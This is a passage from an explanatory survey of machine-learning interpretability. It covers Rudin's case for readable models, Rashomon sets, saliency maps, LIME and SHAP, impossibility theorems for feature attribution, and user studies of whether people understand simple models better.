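1. When the columns of a dataset are meaningful and an analyst has prepared them well, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.
2. A separate explanation of a black box cannot match it everywhere, since otherwise it could replace the black box, so some explanations will be wrong.
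3. People need to find a model's errors and combine its output with facts it lacks. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it.
4. When someone's health or freedom is at stake, a flawed model costs more than the extra computing and expert time that a readable one requires.

She concluded that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use a black box. She suggested a rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

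Most of the dispute is about accuracy. If readable models were much less accurate, a hospital might reasonably accept imperfect explanations in return for fewer deaths. Rudin's evidence came largely from fields she had worked in. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

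### The Rashomon set

One possible reason a simple model can be as good as a complex one starts from Breiman's observation that very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He named this effect after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. When Breiman removed 2–3% of his data at random, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He took this as a warning against trusting any one equation as a description of nature.

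Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, saw it as grounds for hope. They defined the Rashomon set as all the models in some large class whose training error is within a small margin, θ (theta), of the lowest:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that fall in this set. If many models are about equally accurate, a readable one may well be among them.

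They first worked this out for an artificial case with 100,000 models, where 1% are nearly as accurate on new data as the best one and the "simple" models are a random sample of them all. One random draw misses the good models 99% of the time. The chance that 526 draws all miss is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent, so a sample of that size almost certainly contains a good model. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the sample has to be about ten times larger.

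Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic theorem requires every model in the Rashomon set to have a simple model close to it, and small changes in a model to produce only small changes in its error. The first condition matters because a large Rashomon set need not contain a linear model. For example, infinitely many networks compute exclusive-or perfectly, but no linear model does.

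Analysts can seldom measure the Rashomon set directly, but Semenova and colleagues suggest that it is probably large if several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset. In that case, it is worth looking for a readable model. They also trained model families of increasing complexity on 52 datasets. In every case, the error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. They recommend increasing complexity only until the error stops falling.

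Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tied the size of the set to noise, where cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two people of the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release, and no model can tell them apart from those inputs alone. Complex models tend to fit the noise and then do badly on new data, so analysts move to simpler classes, where a larger share of the models are close to the best. Breiman's diabetes results fit this account, since the forest was wrong on 24% of cases and beat the single tree by only 1.1 points. His glass results fit less well, since the forest was wrong on 22% of cases but beat the tree by 8.4 points. A high error rate alone therefore does not indicate that a simple model will be accurate enough.

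The theory also allows for datasets where the argument fails. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin, Semenova and others, most real tabular datasets seem to have large Rashomon sets, but it is easy to construct datasets with tiny ones.

### When readability must cost accuracy

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats readability as a limit on which models a training procedure may choose. It splits a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model available, and estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the choice can never reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error.

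Whether a readable model or a complex one is more accurate can depend on the amount of data. Suppose the best possible complex model has an error of 10% and the best possible readable one 12%. Estimating them from a small dataset adds 6 points to the complex model's error and 2 to the readable one's, for totals of 16% and 14%, so the readable model is more accurate. The standard bound on estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so with a hundred times more data the additions might fall to 0.6 and 0.2 points. The complex model would then be more accurate, with an error of 10.6% against 12.2%. With plentiful data, choosing a readable model reduces accuracy whenever the best possible readable model has a higher error than the best possible complex one.

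Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case where requiring a readable rule makes learning take longer. The rule has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no known algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time. The same rule can be rewritten as a long list of three-way "or" statements that must all be true, and an algorithm can learn that version efficiently. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 possible statements of this kind, so the learnable version may be unreadable.

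*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but says they lose performance when the outcome depends on interactions among many inputs. An extreme example is a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are on. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output without the third, so a model built from terms that each use only one or two inputs can do no better than guessing.

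Images are full of such interactions. One pixel's brightness is almost no evidence of whether a photograph contains a chair, and moving the chair slightly changes thousands of pixels. On Breiman's handwritten digits, which were only 16 by 16 pixels, a single tree got 17.1% wrong, while a neural network designed for the task got 5.1% wrong. There is also little noise to limit complex models, because what a picture shows determines its label. Rudin concedes that neural networks dominate both vision and language for this reason. Breiman had also listed speech recognition among the problems where simple statistical models obviously did not apply.

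Rudin also worked on readable image models. Her group built networks whose last stage compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head or feathers of a particular bird, and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But only the final comparison can be inspected, and the layers that determine what counts as similar are still those of an ordinary deep network.

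### Benchmarks since 2024

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes itself as the largest comparison of readable tabular models, with 16 methods and 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) did best on the 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. No method was consistently ahead on the 79 classification datasets. Models designed to be especially compact took much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

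That ranking compares readable models only with each other, so it does not measure how much accuracy they lose relative to opaque ones. The same paper does cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between readability and accuracy. But in an older comparison by Johansson and colleagues, random forests beat the main transparent model by just under 5 percentage points of accuracy on average across 16 drug-research tasks, according to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025). The random forests also led by about 0.1 in AUC, ten times the gap in the pneumonia case, where the transparent model was ahead.

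Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. A tabular foundation model is a transformer that trains once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It then takes a new table's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. The main test is TabArena, which has 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the datasets range from 748 to 150,000 rows and come from fields including finance and healthcare. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000. A method with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of head-to-head comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead should win about 91%.

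| Method | Type | Date | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | June 2025 | 1532 |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network | June 2025 | 1569 |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | September 2026 | 1631 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | September 2026 | 1866 |

The 2025 ratings come from *TabArena* (2025) and the later ones from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Ratings depend somewhat on which other methods are compared, so the gap between the two years is approximate. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 should beat the 2025 boosted trees about 87% of the time. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested their foundation model on a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and includes tasks such as predicting later records from earlier ones. Their model came tenth of 41 methods, and on the 44 regression datasets other foundation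 models, including TabPFN-3.5, ranked above it.

These results weaken Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Pretrained networks now lead on a benchmark with many datasets from the kinds of fields she had in mind. In 2018 she argued that simple models usually match complex ones, but the complex ones were then mainly boosted trees, random forests and ordinary neural networks. A readable model that still matches boosted trees is now probably less accurate than the best available predictor.

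A transparent model with a much lower Elo rating may not be much less accurate, because Elo reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. TabArena also reports how much a method's error would fall, on average, if the best method for each dataset replaced it. The reduction is 11% for TabPFN-3 and 7% for TabPFN-3.5, although the two are 235 Elo points apart. An 11% reduction would lower an error of 0.20 to 0.178. Whether a difference of that size justifies using an unreadable model depends on the decision being made. The difference could be even smaller on a noisy problem, such as predicting rearrest.

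## From 2013: explanations fitted to finished black boxes

Readable models can compete on tables of patients or loans, but on images and text, deep networks left them far behind. Researchers who wanted explanations there mostly turned to post-hoc methods. The best-known methods take a single input and score each part of it by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers call these scores feature attributions. ("Feature" here means one of the model's inputs, such as a pixel or a column in a table, not something the network represents internally.)

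### Gradient saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a network's score for some class, such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but for tiny changes to one particular image it behaves almost as if it were:

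score of a nearby image ≈ b + w₁ × pixel 1 + w₂ × pixel 2 + …

Each w is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, or how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. Making a map takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Back-propagate from that score to find the derivative for every pixel. Training uses almost the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed.
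3. Ignore the signs. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so keep the largest of the three derivatives.
4. Draw the results as a picture, with larger numbers brighter.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to enter a 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, although their network had learned only from labels, not object positions. They got 46.4% of images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from positions. So the maps did contain information about where objects were.

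Derivatives describe only tiny changes, which can make an important input look irrelevant. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the score to 0. Integrated Gradients corrects for this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

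### Randomising the network

Researchers had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that depends on what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. In their first test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with random numbers, working back from the output in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. In the second, they trained networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

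| Method | Difference from the plain gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses a late layer whose units cover regions of the image, so the map is coarse | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value | Mixed |
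| Integrated Gradients | Averages along a path, then multiplies by the distance from the baseline | Mixed |

Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers of Inception v3 had randomized weights. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no neural network. Someone looking for a fault in a network could therefore be convinced by a map that would look almost the same if the network had learned nothing.

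The two mixed results came from multiplying by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so the map is also 0 there and shows the digit's outline whatever the network does. A bird was still recognisable in its map after several stages of randomisation, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the class had changed completely. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the first layers were randomised.

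The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on this task, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Passing also shows only that a method responds to the weights, not that its maps are right.

Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted pixels. Rudin printed maps of the same dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Papers usually print only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

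### LIME: a linear model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to a model's internals. Like TREPAN, it queries a black box with artificial inputs, but instead of growing one tree for the whole model, it fits a small linear model to the behaviour around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave a procedure that works as follows for a program that classifies messages:

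1. Make several thousand copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ (sigma) is a width that the user chooses. If σ is 0.5, a copy at distance 0.25 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 1 gets 0.02.
4. Select a small number of words, perhaps ten, that best predict the recorded probabilities.
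5. Fit a linear model to those words, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of weight × (classifier's probability − linear model's prediction)².

The coefficients are the explanation. The presence of a word with a coefficient of +0.2 adds about 20 percentage points to the probability. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem, though LIME's approximate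 explanation did.

However, a linear model of word or patch deletions cannot explain every prediction. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, the presence or absence of particular patches does not explain the label. A linear model will also fit poorly if the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Users can measure how well the model fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting this.

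### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produced explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each input. They wanted these numbers to meet three conditions. The numbers and the base value must add up to the model's output. An input that is absent must get zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall. Only the Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members, meet all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee called the method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

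Take an invented loan model that gives an applicant 2 points for having a job and 4 more for having both a job and savings. Half of all applicants have a job, and half of each group have savings. To explain the score of 6 for someone with both, first find the average score of all applicants who match what we know:

| What we know about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Has a job | 4 |
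| Has savings | 3 |
| Has both | 6 |

If we learn about the job first, the job raises the expected score from 2 to 4, and the savings then raise it from 4 to 6. If we learn about the savings first, they raise it from 2 to 3, and the job raises it from 3 to 6. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

job: (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5

savings: (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

Together with the base value of 2, these make 6. For M inputs, the general formula is

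φᵢ = sum over all sets S without input i of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ (phi) is the Shapley value of input i, v(S) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are ½, as above.

With 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so practical versions use a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but weights the copies differently. A copy with k of the M inputs present gets a weight of (M − 1) / (C × k × (M − k)), where C is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. With four inputs, the weight is 0.25 for copies with one or three present and 0.125 for copies with two. Nearly empty copies count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives most weight to copies close to the original.

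The three conditions don't settle what v should be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) emphasises that Lundberg and Lee's proof of uniqueness holds only once v is chosen, and that the choice affects the results. Suppose another loan model gives 4 points for a job and ignores savings, but all the applicants with jobs have savings and nobody else does. Learning that an applicant has savings then raises the expected score from 2 to 4, because it reveals that they have a job. If v is this expected score, job and savings each get a Shapley value of 1. If we instead treat the two as independent, which makes the calculation easier, the job gets 2 and savings get 0. The first answer gives half the credit to an input the model never uses. The second relies on imaginary applicants, such as people with jobs but no savings, who may not appear in the training data.

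### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often assume that if income has a positive attribution, more income would raise the score, and that if an input's attribution is near zero, the input doesn't matter. In a study of cancer trials, for example, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

This can go wrong even in a model with one input. Suppose the output is x² − x, the actual input is 1 and the baseline is −1. The output is 0 at the input and 2 at the baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both require the attributions to add up to the difference, so the single input gets an attribution of −2. Yet raising x slightly above 1 would increase the output. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the user wanted to know the effect of small changes to the current input.

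Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen at any input. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is just a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

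SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The plain gradient and LIME fall outside the theorem.

It also makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range the user is asking about, though one such training example is enough. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't.

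Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues can choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution, and construct a model that has both. They bend the model away from the input until its average over the baseline gives the attribution they want. A rising model and a falling one can thus have identical attributions, and nobody can tell them apart from the attributions alone. In statistical terms, for any rule that uses only the attributions,

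specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst cases over all the models in question. If a rule is sure to recognise falling models at least 80% of the time, it can be sure of recognising rising ones at most 20% of the time. A weighted coin does as well.

This result limits what a user can be sure of, but the methods might work better on real trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether five explanation methods could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by varying each input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy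 copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. The plain gradient had passed the randomisation tests, so a method can respond to a network's weights and still be a poor guide to how the network's output will change.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For instance, to find out whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray, one can change the watermark and look at the output. For a mark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence of a given size over 90% of the time without false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

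### Rudin's dilemma and the idealization reply

Rudin objects that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong, because otherwise it could replace the black box. This applies to every surrogate model. If a surrogate agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and someone who cannot tell which 10% has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

Running the surrogate and the black box on the same case shows whether their outputs agree there, but not whether they will agree on untried cases or whether they reached the same output for the same reason. Rudin gives the example of journalists at ProPublica, who fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to predict the scores accurately even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin proposed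 calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Philosophers of science have replied that useful models are often false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Real molecules have size and do attract each other, but at ordinary pressures this makes so little difference that the law still explains why a heated tyre gets harder. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that LIME's linear models can work the same way. Their computations are very different from the network's, and their predictions sometimes differ too, but Fleisher thinks they can still give real understanding. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly answers Rudin that scientific models have never had to be strictly true, and tries to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

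Sullivan had earlier argued, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, that scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing its internals. They are limited instead by "link uncertainty", which is doubt about how the patterns a model relies on are connected to the phenomenon it predicts. The pneumonia model illustrates this, because doctors could read its asthma term perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about asthma. The idea remains under discussion, for example in Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026). Link uncertainty concerns the link between a model and the world, and a surrogate adds another link, between itself and the model, that can also fail.

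The reply refutes the claim that a false model can never explain anything, but it also requires that whatever the surrogate omits not matter for the question being asked. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, at high pressures and low temperatures. Users of a surrogate similarly need to know when it breaks down, and they may not learn this by checking it on familiar data.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

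Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this condition on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Each of their surrogates was the original network with one part simplified, so it was much closer to the original than LIME's are. If even these diverge from the original on new inputs, a good match on familiar data is weak evidence that cruder surrogates are faithful.

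The first task was matching brackets. The network read strings such as "([]{})" and had to predict which closing bracket came next. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head selects where to copy information from by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a list for each earlier position, called the key. The first head seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used the depth to find the bracket that was still open.

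Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head's queries and keys, which had 32 numbers each. One method kept only the few directions in which they varied most across a sample of training strings, a common way to make activations easy to plot. Another grouped them into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. With only four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

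The original was also right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A version with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded. The main directions captured whether a depth was odd or even, so the simplified head tended to pick a bracket two levels off. The simplification had discarded finer distinctions between depths, which varied less in the training sample but which the network needed for unfamiliar strings.

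A third simplification made the second head attend only to its top-scoring position, instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Someone studying it would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting, whereas the first two simplifications would have led them to underestimate it.

Next, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and tested the result on new Java code and on three languages absent from training, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models consistently matched the original's predictions less often on the new languages. The gap was largest when they simplified a head that helps repeat a word from earlier in the code. With that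 head reduced to 16 directions, the simplified and original models made the same prediction for 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. Gaps were smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

There was no visible gap, however, on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps to predict a bracket. In a third task, turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no gap when the verb "jump" appeared in new combinations, but there was a small one for longer sequences. A simplified model can therefore approximate the original well on one kind of new input and badly on another, and Friedman and colleagues could tell which only by running the original as well. They studied small models and simplified one part at a time, and they expected that simplifying a whole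 circuit might cause larger gaps. The question of whether a simplified model still matches the original on new inputs also applies to later surrogates, including those built from sparse autoencoders.

### How researchers regard these methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use feature attributions, but many no longer accept a plausible-looking result as evidence about a network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) proposes an image model that produces its own saliency maps, then checks those maps with the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite saliency maps as a warning that a method can reveal a striking pattern that is only weakly connected to the computation.

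Adebayo is also the last author of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from Guide Labs, which develops language models meant to be interpretable from the start and so is an interested party. Madsen and colleagues call post-hoc tools useful but object that attributions often measure sensitivity to small changes, not the effect of a change that a person would care about. They still use attribution in their own model but changed the training to suit it. The model learns by filling in hidden words, so removing a word to measure its effect no longer creates an input unlike anything in training.

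## From 2018: whether people understand simpler models better

Rudin's case for readable models depends partly on people noticing a model's mistakes and knowing when to overrule it. Modellers have often assumed that anyone can do this if the model is short and its workings are visible. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption by giving people models and measuring what they could do with them.

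### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden model

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not change them to fit the results.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. One group worked alone, and the others had help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either all eight or only two, and people saw either its weights or just its predictions, which made four groups of about 250. Both models gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the flats, so the groups differed in little except how the model looked.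 The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After practising on ten flats, participants were shown twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The last two flats had odd layouts that the model overpriced. One was a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula gives $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The other was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms.

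People who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so the small visible model was the most simulatable, as expected. But people who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result held in their second experiment too. Most participants apparently didn't work out the eight-term sum, though it is easy enough with a pencil.

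On the ten ordinary flats, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than if they had copied the model's predictions. People with a simple model followed its predictions about as closely as people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs.

The most surprising result was that seeing the weights made people worse at catching a large error on the odd flats. On the invented flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. On the real one, their estimates were further from the true price.

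| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's output, and half saw a warning about odd layouts | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

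Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, since someone busy with the weights may not notice that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's output still on the screen. People who could see the weights had correctly guessed a high figure. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and their low guesses happened to pull their own estimates towards a sensible price.

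The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but showing the weights still did harm, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. The harm nearly disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the overload account, but the message also included a request to consider the layout, so it could have helped people who had noticed the layout but found the price convincing because they could see how the model calculated it.

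The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $600,000, sees the model's prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. It also did not change when the researchers relabelled the black box as a human expert.

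These results come from lay people using one kind of model in one domain. The researchers learned more from the visible weights. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and used this to design flats it would misprice. They were looking for inputs that would break the model, whereas the participants were pricing one flat at a time. The doctors who found the asthma term in the pneumonia model were also inspecting the model itself, and they had medical knowledge to check it against.

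### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

People who build readable models usually limit their size, but size can mean several things. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the parts of a rule set separately. They invented aliens with dietary preferences and aliens who needed medicines, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A rule might connect the weather and an alien's mood to the foods it would accept. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a learning program produces.

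Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was right, or worked out whether changing one fact would alter the answer. Of the 900 people who signed up, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed attentive enough to be included in the analysis, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

People slowed down most when a rule set introduced new concepts, which are terms defined as a combination of conditions and then used in later rules. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra line added only about one second, and repeating the same condition in several lines made no significant difference.

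Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out its full conditions than when it used a named concept. They had expected names to help, since they make the later rules shorter. Named concepts may be harder to scan for, because the reader has to find the definition first.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But questions about the effect of a change took longer than plain predictions and produced more mistakes. These questions are also the closest to the stricter test of understanding, which is whether people can predict what will happen when something changes.

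In another experiment, with 1,000 participants, people did make more errors when a model took more arithmetic and logical operations to run by hand. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* that errors rose both in running the model and in answering "what if" questions about it.

People's opinions of a model are a less reliable guide to how well they understand it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people found larger models more comprehensible on one dataset and smaller ones on another. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people compared pairs of equally good solutions to a packing problem and consistently preferred the less complex one. But only one of the three kinds of complexity studied affected how fast they decided,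 and webcam tracking showed no effect of complexity on where they looked. People may prefer simple solutions without understanding them better.

People who spend longer on an explanation aren't necessarily checking it more carefully. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, people generally took longer over more complex kinds of explanation but spent no more time on cases with wrong explanations than on cases with right ones.

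### Black boxes that people could predict

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable models with black boxes in two studies of 168 people each. In one, people who worked in education used models that predicted whether a Portuguese school student would fail. In the other, people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

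Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula, and one black box, with or without a SHAP chart for the case they would be asked about. The researchers also listed which inputs mattered most overall for every model. Participants then had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important input.

On average, people did no better with the readable models on either task, and they rated those models as more confusing. In the education study, people who saw a black box and no SHAP chart made the best predictions. With the decision tree, many people chose an input at the top or bottom of the diagram as the most important, even though the list of important inputs showed a different one. Bell and colleagues concluded that people can know what a system does without knowing how it works, as they do with a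 television.

But predicting a yes-or-no output for one case is a weak test. A teacher who knows hardly anything about the model could reason that a student with a record of failed courses will probably fail again, and that any decent model would predict this. The second task was ambiguous. Some participants named the most important input for the case in front of them instead of the most important one overall, so Bell and colleagues think the scores were too low. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the two kinds of model were equally understandable.

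Bell and colleagues add that black boxes may be both the most explainable and the most accurate models. For the houses, they measured what share of the 25% that a model ranked highest were really above the price threshold. The best black box, which used boosted trees, scored 0.85, and the best readable model scored 0.78. But participants saw a different black box, a random forest, which scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. The best models of each kind were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy in both studies.

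### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

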